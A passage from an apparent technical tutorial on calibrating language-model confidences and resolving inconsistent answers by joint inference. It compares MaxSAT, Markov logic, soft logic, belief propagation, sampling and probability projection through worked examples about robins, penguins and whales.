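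**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. For a true-or-false question, one can read off the probabilities of "true" and "false". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes strong evidence that base models' token probabilities are typically well calibrated. Longer answers are harder to score because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but have separate probabilities.

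The measured confidence also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models trained as assistants and read each answer's token probabilities after different prompts. After a bare question, the average probability was 0.149 and the AUROC was 0.568. After the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence, they were 0.732 and 0.757. Someone comparing judgments should therefore use the same form of prompt for all of them, preferably the one that produced the answers.

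**Repeated sampling.** Sampling a model repeatedly gives an estimate of its confidence in an answer, namely the share of samples that agree on it, without access to token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning and found this measure well calibrated in base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence. They argue that the calibration is a by-product of training. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that share would improve its predictions, so training should remove the error. This argument requires that the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. Calibration was not reliable in models that reasoned step by step first or were trained as assistants.

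Agreement among a model's samples carries some information about accuracy, but the level of agreement isn't the probability that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that when at least 80% of the model's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) did find that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

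**Stated percentages.** The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. Smaller models' stated confidence can be much less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

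Difficulty had a large effect on calibration. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models put the chance at 34.2% on average, but only 9.6% of guesses were that close. On easy question sets, most models were underconfident. Models that reason before answering were better calibrated on the age questions, with an error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

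Joint inference relies on a model's answers to easy questions to correct its answers to hard ones. If the model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, joint inference gives too much weight to the answers most likely to be wrong and too little to the answers that should correct them.

A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to correctness when someone else supplies the statement, as the person building a constraint graph usually does. When Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, the models' ratings barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

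None of the three methods is reliable enough to use without a check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated by one measure and poorly by another. Further training can reduce calibration error. One combined measure is the average stated confidence among samples that gave the most common answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a training method reduced this measure's calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

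Someone who cannot train the model can adjust its confidences using questions with known answers. BeliefBank multiplied every confidence by a number learned from such questions. REFLEX rescaled its raw scores, which tended to bunch near 0 and 1. Mitchell and colleagues tuned how much weight the model's confidences got relative to the constraints, and found that this setting needed more care than the cut-off for discarding doubtful constraints. The chemist could do the same with questions about well-studied compounds, if those questions are roughly as hard as the ones about the new compound.

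### Kinds of constraint

Negation is a useful constraint because a model can be asked about the denial of any statement. In 2023, Kassner and colleagues removed one kind of rule at a time from REFLEX. Removing negation lowered consistency the most, from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the implications lowered it to 93.8%. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy.

Some multiple-choice questions ask for the best answer when more than one could be true. A beach ball, for example, could hold oxygen or water. REFLEX therefore has a hard constraint that at least one option is true and a soft constraint against choosing more than one.

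Denying an implication's conclusion also means denying its condition. If every dog is an animal, something that is not an animal is not a dog. A set of answers can satisfy every implication by being "false" throughout. To discourage this, BeliefBank had weaker rules that ran from conclusion to condition, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …", listing all the animals known to have tails.

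Comparisons are asymmetric, so asking about two reports in both orders can reveal a model that picks whichever comes first. The asymmetry depends on the wording, because two equally good reports can each be "at least as good as" the other. Comparisons are usually transitive too, so a model that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A has made at least one mistake.

The axioms of probability apply to the confidences themselves:

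- The probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1.
- If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
- The probability that A and B are both true is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and no greater than the smaller of the two.

The sparrow example from the first section breaks these rules. The model gives 0.95 to "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.90 to "birds have feet", so the probability that a sparrow has feet must be at least 0.85. But it also gives 0.60 to the denial, which leaves only 0.40 for a sparrow having feet. The size of the gap indicates how serious the conflict is, which true-or-false answers would not show.

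### Where the constraints come from

Kassner and colleagues gathered 2,612 rules for BeliefBank from two general-knowledge databases, ConceptNet and WordNet. They checked the implications by hand. For exclusions, they assumed that two categories at the same level under one heading, such as birds and fish, never overlap.

Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, gets its constraints from an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. ConCoRD weights each constraint by the classifier's confidence and discards those below a cut-off. In REFLEX, the model writes a rule when it explains a statement and rates how strongly it accepts the rule. Jung and colleagues' maieutic prompting also takes its constraints from a model's explanations, but does not ask the model to confirm them.

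| Source | Coverage | Cost | Evidence about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (BeliefBank) | Rules about 121 general concepts, for animals and plants | People must select and check the rules | The rules are not guaranteed to hold for every animal or plant |
| Entailment classifier (ConCoRD) | Any two statements, but no rules that need several conditions together | 9,900 ordered pairs to check for 100 statements | Accuracy depends on the classifier, and the best one varies by task |
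| The model itself (REFLEX) | Any topic the model can explain, including rules with several conditions | Many calls to the model for each question | In 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved a missing rule and 10% an incorrect one |

The most useful comparison would be the share of rules that are false, but the available evidence is mostly indirect. The REFLEX figures come only from questions REFLEX got wrong, so they do not give the overall error rate of its rules. In BeliefBank, the rules also filled in part of the answer key, so a false rule could introduce the same mistake into the system's answers and the key, and go undetected.

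In one direct comparison, Mitchell and colleagues ran the same solver on the BeliefBank questions with both kinds of constraint. The classifier's constraints gave a higher F1 than the handwritten ones, at 0.914 against 0.862 for the smaller of two question-answering models and 0.931 against 0.905 for the larger. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly following fixed rules. The classifier's constraints were not necessarily true more often, since ConCoRD could drop doubtful ones and weight the rest individually. With another classifier, the larger model's F1 fell to 0.892, below its score with the handwritten constraints.

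Rules written by a model can look sound when they are invalid. REFLEX inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery from the premises that some animals do and that a spider is an animal. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise covers only some animals. A person can spot this error quickly, so it makes sense to have a model propose rules and a person check those that most influence the result.

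### When a constraint should be soft

"Birds fly" is true of most birds but not of penguins. In an invented example, a model assigns 0.98 confidence to "a penguin is a bird" and 0.90 to "penguins cannot fly". Both judgments are correct. But if "birds fly" is a hard constraint, joint inference must reject one of them, so it rejects the one with lower confidence and concludes that penguins fly.

If breaking the rule instead carries a penalty of 0.80, the choice with the lowest total penalty is to break it and keep both correct judgments. But a soft rule protects an exception only when the model's confidence in the exception is high enough. If the model's confidence that penguins cannot fly were 0.70, the same rule would again lead to the conclusion that they can. The model's answer about penguins probably already reflects its general knowledge of birds, so adding the rule may count some of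 that evidence twice.

The penalty should therefore be lower for rules with more exceptions. BeliefBank could not make this distinction, because it used one weight for all exclusions and forward implications and another for the backward rules. ConCoRD and REFLEX weight each rule separately, but a model's confidence in "birds fly" can be very high without reflecting how many birds don't.

Hard constraints suit rules that follow from logic, arithmetic or the meaning of words. Generalisations, rules from a fallible classifier, and logical rules whose statements are ambiguous should be soft. For example, REFLEX rejected mountain glaciers as a source that "could always provide freshwater" based on a literal reading of "always", because the glaciers will not last forever. Someone could accept both that statement and its denial by reading "always" differently in each.

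If every rule is soft, several weak rules can together outweigh a strong one. In the BeliefBank tests, the model correctly judged that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this. Rats catch mice, have tails and share other features with cats, and each feature weakly suggested that a rat is a cat. Together these weak rules outweighed a strong rule that a rat is not a feline. A hard constraint would have prevented the mistake. Giving the weak rules a lower combined weight might also have prevented it, since the shared features are not independent evidence.

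## Solving for the best joint set of answers

With the confidences and constraints settled, a program can score every possible set of answers and look for the one with the highest score.

### The objective

Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to statement i, and let xᵢ be 1 if a set accepts the statement and 0 if it rejects it. Let w꜀ be the weight of constraint c, and let b꜀ be 1 if the set breaks that constraint and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the set with the highest value of

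Σ xᵢ ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] − Σ w꜀b꜀.

The first sum adds up the log-odds of the accepted statements, and the second subtracts the weights of the broken constraints. A hard constraint has infinite weight.

This is the logarithm of the objective that Mitchell and colleagues use in ConCoRD. When their classifier gives a relation a probability of q, breaking that relation multiplies a set's score by 1 − q, which is equivalent to a weight of −ln(1 − q). A relation with a probability of about 0.86 therefore has a weight of 2.

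In an invented example, a model gives 0.95 to "a robin is a bird", 0.60 to "a robin is a mammal" and 0.40 to "a robin lays eggs". Its raw answers are that a robin is a bird, is a mammal and does not lay eggs. Two constraints, that a bird is not a mammal and that a bird lays eggs, each have a weight of 2.

It is easier to count what each set gives up. Overriding an answer costs the size of its log-odds, which is 2.944 for the bird and 0.405 for each of the others. The raw answers override nothing but break both constraints, so they cost 4. Changing the answers about the mammal and the eggs costs 0.81 and breaks no constraint, which makes it the cheapest of the eight possible sets:

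| Bird | Mammal | Lays eggs | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.81 | 56.3% |
| Yes | No | No | 2.41 | 11.4% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.41 | 11.4% |
| No | Yes | No | 2.94 | 6.7% |
| No | No | No | 3.35 | 4.4% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3.35 | 4.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 3.76 | 3.0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.00 | 2.3% |

The solution depends on how the scheme turns confidence into a penalty for overriding an answer. In a scheme like that of Kassner and colleagues, where the penalty equals the confidence, rejecting "bird" adds 0.95, while changing the other two answers adds 0.60 each, or 1.20 together. If breaking a constraint adds 1, the solution with the lowest total penalty is that a robin is not a bird. Multiplying all the confidences by the same number cannot give the correct set the lowest total, because rejecting "bird" would still add less than changing the other two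 answers. Log-odds avoid this mistake because they give a small penalty for overriding an answer at 0.60, which is barely better than a guess.

The result also depends on the balance between answers and constraints. ConCoRD multiplies the log-odds by a number β and the constraint weights by 1 − β, so the constraints have no effect at β = 1 and the model's confidences have no effect at β = 0. In the robin example, the correct set scores best for any β between 0 and about 0.83, and the raw answers score best above that.

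The same objective applies to questions with several candidate answers. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. A hard constraint requires exactly one answer to each question, and a soft one penalizes choosing Tbilisi for both. In the best set, the answer for Georgia is still Tbilisi, and the answer for Afghanistan is the model's second choice, Kabul.

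### The best set and the probability of each answer

The last column of the table gives each set a probability proportional to e^(−cost). Adding up the probabilities of the sets that accept each statement gives 0.81 that a robin is a bird, 0.25 that it is a mammal and 0.75 that it lays eggs. These probabilities lead to the same three answers as the best set, but also show which answers are doubtful. The best set has a probability of 0.56, so even if all the numbers are right, there is a 0.44 chance that it contains a mistake.

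The best joint set can also differ from the answers chosen one at a time. Suppose a question has three candidate answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and exactly one is right. The best set accepts the first and rejects the others. Judging each candidate separately rejects all three, because each is more likely false than true, and this breaks the constraint that one must be right. Yet rejecting all three gets 2 of the 3 judgments right, compared with an average of 1.8 for the best set. The best set is more useful when the answers have to fit together, but item-by-item probabilities are better for deciding which answers to check.

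The best set and the individual probabilities can differ more when a statement has many consequences. Suppose "a robin is a bird" has a probability of 0.95 and implies ten other statements, each through a rule with a weight of 2, and the model gives each of those statements a probability of 0.5. The best set accepts all eleven statements, which breaks no rule and contradicts none of the model's answers. But the probability that a robin is a bird falls to 0.06, although the model has given no evidence against it. If a robin is not a bird, all ten rules hold whatever the other answers are, so 1,024 sets that reject the statement break no rule. Each is less likely than the best set, but their combined probability is higher.

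Mitchell and colleagues noticed a related problem in which a few false consequences could overturn a belief in the best set, even when most of its other consequences were true. They changed the scoring to favour sets that accept both a statement and its consequence over sets that satisfy the rule another way, and this consistently improved their results.

### Weighted MaxSAT

Finding the best set of answers is a weighted MaxSAT problem. A MaxSAT solver takes a list of clauses, each made up of statements or their denials joined by "or". In the weighted version, as Paxian and Biere define it in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* (2026), each clause has a weight, and the solver tries to assign true or false to each statement so that the satisfied clauses have the greatest total weight.

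The robin problem has five clauses. The model's answers become "bird" with a weight of 2.944, "mammal" with 0.405 and "not eggs" with 0.405. The constraints become "not bird or not mammal" and "not bird or eggs", each with a weight of 2. BeliefBank passed clauses like these to the solver Z3, and ConCoRD used RC2.

One family of exact solvers finds cores, which are groups of clauses that cannot all be satisfied. "Bird", "mammal" and "not bird or not mammal" form a core, so any set of answers must give up at least one of them, for a penalty of at least 0.405. "Bird", "not eggs" and "not bird or eggs" form another core with the same minimum penalty. Giving up "bird" would resolve both cores, but its penalty is far more than 0.81, so every set has a total penalty of at least 0.81. The solver then finds a set with a penalty of exactly 0.81, which proves that this set is the best.

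Finding the best joint set of answers is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with its size. A graph of 350 true-or-false statements has more than 10¹⁰⁵ possible sets of answers. Still, Mitchell and colleagues report that a solver can efficiently find an approximate solution for most of their problems.

Solvers also continue to improve. *An Efficient Core-Guided Solver for Weighted Partial MaxSAT* (Pan et al., 2025) describes a solver that helped its developers take the top two places in the exact weighted category of the 2024 MaxSAT competition. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Integer Linear Programming Preprocessing for Maximum Satisfiability* that most solvers in recent competitions also use integer linear programming, a general method for optimizing whole-number choices. Simplifying problems with integer linear programming techniques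 before solving them improved five of the six leading solvers they tested.

Solvers can have bugs. Paxian and Biere generated random problems to expose them and published a collection of small failing cases. The 2024 competition made these a mandatory check, which helped cut the average failure rate by more than half. Anyone can recompute the penalty of the set a solver returns, but that does not show whether another set has a lower penalty.

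When a graph is too large for an exact solver, a program can use local search. *Tuffy* (2011), which describes a system for large problems of this kind, gives the steps of a method called WalkSAT:

1. Start with a random set of answers.
2. Pick a broken clause at random.
3. Half the time, flip a random statement in that clause. Otherwise, flip the statement in it that lowers the cost most.
4. Keep a record of the cheapest set so far, repeat from step 2, and start again from a new random set after a fixed number of flips.

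The robin example shows why a search sometimes has to accept a worse set. Suppose it reaches the set in which a robin is a mammal, is not a bird and does not lay eggs. This set is consistent and has a penalty of 2.94. Changing any one answer raises the penalty to at least 3.35, so a search that accepted only improvements would stop there. WalkSAT has to flip "bird", because that is the only broken clause, and it can then reach the correct set. Simulated annealing also accepts some changes that make a set worse.

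Weighted MaxSAT is a good first choice when the constraints are explicit and the user needs one set of answers. For about 20 statements or fewer, a program can check every combination, which gives the best set and the exact probability of each answer.

### Markov logic

Markov logic, which Richardson and Domingos introduced in *Markov logic networks* (2006), lets someone write a weighted rule such as "if X is a bird, X lays eggs" once and have a program apply it to every X, instead of writing a separate clause for each bird. The probability of a complete set of answers is proportional to exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ is the number of cases in which the rule holds. One can add the model's answers as rules about single statements, weighted by their log-odds.

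Markov logic defines the problem but not a method for solving it. Finding the most probable set of answers is again a weighted MaxSAT problem. Finding the probability of each answer is harder because it requires summing over all possible sets, so programs usually estimate it by sampling.

A weight is easy to interpret when a rule stands alone. With a weight of 2 and no other evidence, a bird lays eggs with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. In the robin example that probability is 0.83, because the model rates "robins lay eggs" as more likely false than true. When rules share statements, a weight no longer corresponds to a single probability. Richardson and Domingos suggest writing down how often each rule should hold, treating those figures as observed frequencies, and having a program learn the weights that reproduce them. Someone without an answer key could do this too, but the weights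 would only be as good as the estimated frequencies.

Markov logic tolerates contradictions. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so one pair of conflicting rules makes the whole set useless. Richardson and Domingos collected 96 rules about a university department from four volunteers. The combined list was inconsistent, but by giving the rules weights, they could still use it to make predictions.

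The main difficulty with Markov logic is the number of cases it must handle. The department's data covered 2,707 people, courses, papers and other items, which gave 4,106,841 possible statements, of which 3,380 were true. A transitivity rule over 100 items produces a million clauses, one for each ordered triple, including triples that repeat an item. Richardson and Domingos reduce the work by building only the part of the graph that a given question needs. Markov logic suits general rules that apply to many similar items, but it offers little advantage over writing the clauses directly for a few dozen unrelated statements.

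### Probabilistic soft logic

Probabilistic soft logic, which Pujara and colleagues used to clean up NELL's facts, makes the search easier by allowing truth values between 0 and 1, so a rule can be partly broken. If "bird" has the value b and "lays eggs" has the value e, the rule "a bird lays eggs" is broken by b − e, or by 0 if e is at least b. If "mammal" has the value m, the rule "a bird is not a mammal" is broken by b + m − 1, or by 0 if b + m is at most 1.

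This change makes the problem convex. The function being minimized is then shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point without getting stuck. In the robin example, the lowest point is still 1 for "bird", 0 for "mammal" and 1 for "lays eggs".

The speed advantage can be large. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that gives each rule its own copy of the truth values it uses. The program adjusts each copy to suit its rule, averages the copies, and repeats until they agree. On the largest test problem, an artificial social network with 66,000 people and 397,000 rules and constraints, this took about 70 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for a commercial solver. The faster method's objective value was within 0.4% of the commercial solver's.

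Bach and colleagues also compared soft logic with Gibbs sampling, a method for estimating probabilities under ordinary true-or-false rules. They used both to sort two collections of scientific papers by topic, with citations as links between papers. Soft logic took less than a second on each collection, while sampling took 111 and 184 seconds. The best version of soft logic was also slightly more accurate, at 72.9% against 71.5% on one collection and 81.8% against 79.7% on the other.

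A truth value of 0.5 does not necessarily mean a 50% chance. Suppose three statements are equally plausible and no two can both be true. Soft logic can give each statement 0.5 without breaking the rule for any pair. These values add up to 1.5, but the statements' probabilities can add up to at most 1 because at most one statement is true. Someone who notices the problem can fix this case by adding a rule that the three values sum to at most 1.

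Rounding the values back to yes or no can also lose accuracy. A rounding method that Bach and colleagues take from earlier work guarantees at least three quarters of the greatest possible satisfied weight. This guarantee is weak for a small problem, since in the robin example it would allow a set of answers in which a robin is both a bird and a mammal.

The form of the penalty also affects the result. Bach and colleagues consider two mutually exclusive claims with evidence of 0.9 and 0.6. If the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall, 0.9 and 0.1 is a best solution, but so is 0.4 and 0.6, which favours the claim with weaker evidence. If the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, the only best solution is 0.65 and 0.35.

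Soft logic is most useful for very large graphs and for ranking statements by support. When a few hundred answers each need a definite yes or no, an exact MaxSAT solver avoids rounding fractional truth values.

### Belief propagation

Belief propagation calculates the probability of each answer by passing messages along the links of the graph. Each message summarises what one side of a link implies about the other.

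In the robin example, "mammal" and "eggs" each send a message to "bird". If a robin is a bird, "mammal" being false contributes its probability, 0.40. "Mammal" being true breaks a constraint, so its probability of 0.60 is multiplied by e⁻² and contributes only 0.08. The total is 0.48. If a robin is not a bird, the total is 1. The message therefore multiplies the odds of "bird" by 0.48. The message from "eggs" does the same, so the odds fall from 19 to about 4.4, which is the probability of 0.81 found earlier. Messages back from "bird" give the probabilities for the other two statements.

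This method is exact and fast when the graph has no loops. But a constraint graph for a model's answers usually has many loops, since related statements tend to constrain each other in several ways. Adding the rule that mammals do not lay eggs, also with a weight of 2, turns the robin graph into a triangle. A message can now travel round the triangle and return to its starting point, where the method counts it as new evidence.

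| Statement | Exact probability | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| A robin is a mammal | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| A robin lays eggs | 0.71 | 0.73 |

All three results are overconfident but lead to the right answers. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013) report in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* that when a graph has a single loop, the method is guaranteed to give the most probable answer for each true-or-false statement in the loop, even if the probability it calculates is wrong.

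Murphy and colleagues tested belief propagation on four networks with many loops. On three of them, including one that doctors use to monitor patients in intensive care, the messages always settled, on average within about 15 rounds, and the results were close to the exact probabilities. The fourth was a medical network linking about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings. In all four cases they tried on it, the probabilities of nearly all the diseases kept jumping between two quite different values.

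The diseases' very low starting probabilities, typically about one in a thousand, contributed to the failure. When Murphy and colleagues replaced them with random values between 0 and 1, the messages settled in all four cases. Averaging the two values gave very poor results. Blending each message with the previous one stopped the jumping in three of the four cases, but some of the probabilities it settled on were far from correct.

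Belief propagation is a good choice for graphs with no loops, and a reasonable one for larger graphs if someone checks it against exact results on small pieces. It should be used with particular caution when confidences are extreme, as they often are with overconfident language models.

### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling estimates the same probabilities by randomly sampling sets of answers. The program starts with any set and updates one statement at a time. It calculates the probability that the statement is true, given the current answers to its neighbours, and marks it true with that probability and false otherwise. After many rounds, the share of rounds in which a statement was marked true is an estimate of its probability.

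Suppose the current set of answers includes "a robin is a mammal" and "a robin does not lay eggs". Adding "a robin is a bird" would raise the log-odds by 2.94 but break two constraints, which subtracts 4. The total is −1.06, so the program accepts the answer with probability 0.26. If the current set instead holds that a robin is not a mammal and lays eggs, the answer breaks neither constraint and the probability is 0.95.

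Loops do not bias the method if it runs long enough, but strong constraints can make the required run impractically long. Suppose a constraint with a weight of 10 favors agreement between two statements, which are equally likely to be both true or both false. If the program starts with both true, it must pass through a disagreement to reach both false, and the chance of entering one is about 1 in 22,000 at each step. A run of a thousand steps would probably give each statement a probability of 1, when the correct value is 0.5. If the constraint is hard, meaning that it rules out disagreement, the program never leaves its starting point. *Lifted Graphical Models* (2011), a survey, warns that sampling then gets stuck in one region and gives an incorrect result.

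Poon and Domingos offer a remedy called MC-SAT in *Sound and Efficient Inference with Probabilistic and Deterministic Dependencies*. At each step, the program randomly chooses which of the constraints satisfied by the current set of answers the next set must also satisfy. It chooses a constraint of weight w with probability 1 − e⁻ʷ, so it almost always keeps the strong ones. It then uses a satisfiability solver to draw a new set, nearly at random, from those that satisfy the chosen constraints. In the example of the two statements, it can jump directly from both true to both false. MC-SAT greatly outperformed Gibbs sampling in their experiments on classifying linked items and on matching records that refer to the same thing.

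MC-SAT needs constraints in explicit logical form. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) notes this limitation for models that store their rules in a neural network, which still rely on variants of Gibbs sampling. MC-SAT is the better choice when the rules are explicit and include hard or very strong constraints. Ordinary Gibbs sampling is adequate when the constraints are weak, and running it from several starting sets can reveal whether it gets stuck.

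### Correcting probabilities by projection

A more modest approach changes the model's probabilities as little as possible to make them obey the laws of probability, without settling on yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its denial. These add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, the nearest pair that adds up to 1.

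This correction reduces the total squared error whether or not A is true:

| | Error of 0.7 and 0.5 | Error of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| A is false | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The reason is geometric. If the two probabilities are plotted as a point on a plane, the pairs that add up to 1 form a straight line that contains both possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Projecting the point onto the line, which means moving it there at a right angle, brings it closer to every point on the line. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared distance to each of them falls by the squared length of the move, which is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

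A list of probabilities is coherent if it follows from some assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world. For every incoherent list, there is a coherent list with a strictly lower total error in every possible case, and no other list does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. This general result goes back to Bruno de Finetti, who in 1974 described coherent probabilities as weighted averages of the possible patterns of truth and falsehood and studied their squared error. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves it for a broad class of error measures.

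The error measure has to be continuous and proper. A measure is proper if people minimize their expected error only by stating the probability they actually hold. Squared error meets both conditions, but absolute error is not proper, because someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 can lower their expected error from 0.48 to 0.47 by claiming 0.65. In the example above, the correction leaves the total absolute error unchanged. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

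Projection can change an answer. In the sparrow example, the model gave 0.95 to "a sparrow is a bird", 0.90 to "birds have feet" and, in effect, 0.40 to "a sparrow has feet". The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55, so the last answer becomes "true". The total squared error falls by at least 0.0675 whatever the truth is, but individual probabilities can become less accurate, as the one for "a sparrow is a bird" does here.

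In other cases, the total error falls but every answer stays the same. If a model gives 0.8 to a false statement and 0.4 to its denial, projection changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. Both answers are still wrong, though the model is less confident in the first. If it gives 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities are already coherent and projection leaves them unchanged.

The guarantee also requires the constraints to be logically valid. In the penguin example, the model gave 0.98 to "a penguin is a bird" and, in effect, 0.10 to "a penguin can fly". Under the false rule that all birds fly, the second probability must be at least as high as the first, so projection changes both to 0.54. The squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.50. The theorem does not apply here because the rule excludes the correct pair of answers.

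Adding log-odds treats agreement between answers as new evidence, but projection does not. If a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.3 to its denial, projection leaves both probabilities unchanged. Joint inference with a hard constraint between the two answers counts them as separate evidence and raises the probability of A to 0.84, which is too high if the second answer only rewords the first.

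## How one wrong answer spreads through the constraint graph

Joint inference can make a set of answers worse when the model is more confident in a wrong answer than in the right answers that contradict it. In an invented example, a model wrongly judges that a whale is a fish. It correctly judges that a whale is a mammal and has no gills, each with a confidence of 0.7. The constraints are that a fish is not a mammal and that it has gills, each with a weight of 2.

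The table gives the cost of each option under the log-odds objective from the previous section, for two levels of confidence in "fish":

| What the set gives up | Cost with "fish" at 0.80 | Cost with "fish" at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| "Fish" | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| "Mammal" and "no gills" | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| "Mammal" and the rule about gills | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Both rules | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Joint inference rejects "fish" at 0.80, and all three answers are right. At 0.90, it keeps "fish" and overturns both correct answers, so the model goes from one mistake to three, even though its final answers are consistent with each other.

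The preferred set of answers changes when the penalty for rejecting "fish" equals the combined penalty for rejecting the other two answers. If p is the confidence in "fish", this happens when p / (1 − p) = (0.7 / 0.3)² = 49/9, so p = 49/58, or about 0.845.

Weaker constraints do less damage. With a weight of 0.5 each, breaking both gives a total penalty of 1.00, which is lower than for any other option at either level of confidence, so all three answers stay the same. But when confidence in "fish" is 0.90, no weight leads to the correct set. Weights below about 0.85 leave the answers unchanged, and weights above it flip both correct answers.

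The error can also spread further. Suppose the model correctly answers that a whale cannot breathe underwater, and a third constraint, with weight 2, is that anything with gills can. If the model's confidence in this answer is 0.55, overriding it adds only 0.20 to the total penalty, so "fish" at 0.90 overturns it too, from two links away. If the confidence is 0.70, overriding all three correct answers adds 2.54, more than the 2.20 for rejecting "fish", and joint inference gets everything right. Extra questions therefore help only if the model answers them reliably enough.

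### Errors that the search adds

A program can spread an error even when the best set of answers is correct. If "fish" is again at 0.80 and the program reconsiders one answer at a time, starting with "mammal", it finds a conflict with "fish" and changes "mammal", because that carries a smaller penalty than breaking the rule. It changes "no gills" for the same reason. By the time it reaches "fish", no other answer contradicts it, so the program stops with three wrong answers. If it had started with "fish", it would have found the correct set at once. If it reconsiders all three answers simultaneously, it reverses them all in the first round, restores them in the second, and keeps alternating.

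In *A bias/variance decomposition for models using collective inference*, Neville and Jensen (2008) separate errors made during inference from errors made in learning the model. They trace inference errors to two causes. Most programs only approximate the best answer, and the information available at the time of prediction varies, for example because different labels are known. Their earlier version of the work, *Bias/Variance Analysis for Relational Domains*, compared three relational models and found that inference could be a significant source of error. The kind of error each model made depended on the data.

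*Ensemble Learning for Relational Data* calls the second effect inference variance: the same model makes different predictions when given different subsets of the true labels. Averaging over several runs can reduce it. *An analysis of how ensembles of collective classifiers improve predictions in graphs* (Eldardiry and Neville, 2012) found that the best combinations of classifiers were designed to reduce errors from both learning and inference. With a language model's answers, one could hold different anchors fixed in each run and treat answers that change between runs as doubtful.

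### Learning from true labels and working with guesses

Relational learners usually train on data in which every neighbour's label is known. When they use the model, they have to rely on guesses.

Suppose two labels are equally common and linked items share a label 95% of the time. A neighbour's true label then shifts the log-odds of an item's label by 2.94. If guesses are right only 70% of the time and their errors are random, a neighbour's guessed label matches the item's true label 68% of the time (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3), so it should shift the log-odds by only 0.75. A program that learned the 2.94 figure and applies it to guesses gives each guess about four times the weight it should have.

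*Recurrent Collective Classification* (Fan and Huang, 2017) tested the consequences with the iterative classification algorithm. Much like the program for the yeast genes, this algorithm repeatedly updates its guess for each item using the item's own attributes and its neighbours' current guesses. Fan and Huang used two collections of research papers, a Facebook network and photographs of horses, and made the task harder by deleting attributes or adding noise to the images. When they trained the algorithm on true neighbour labels, it was sometimes less accurate than a classifier that ignored the links, even on its own training data.

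The task on the photographs was to separate the horse from the background, with each pixel linked to its neighbours. The algorithm eventually labelled every pixel as background. The classifier that ignored the links did the same, so the links were not the only cause.

To remedy this, Fan and Huang ran the whole sequence of guesses during training and adjusted the model to improve the final labels. With 90% of the attributes deleted from the research papers, their method kept accuracy on the training data at about 90%, while the other methods fell to about 50%. The improvement on new data was smaller. Stacked models, which Kou and Cohen described in 2007 and Fast and Jensen later analysed, address the same mismatch by learning from guessed labels.

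Explicit constraints avoid part of this problem. "A fish has gills" describes how two true statements relate, and the confidence in the answer "a whale is a fish" separately represents the doubt about that answer. The problem returns if that confidence is too high or if the program treats its current guesses as facts.

### Cautious inference

McDowell, Gupta and Aha (2009), in *Cautious Collective Classification*, studied how to keep doubtful guesses from influencing their neighbours too much. They call a method cautious if it accounts for how uncertain each guess is.

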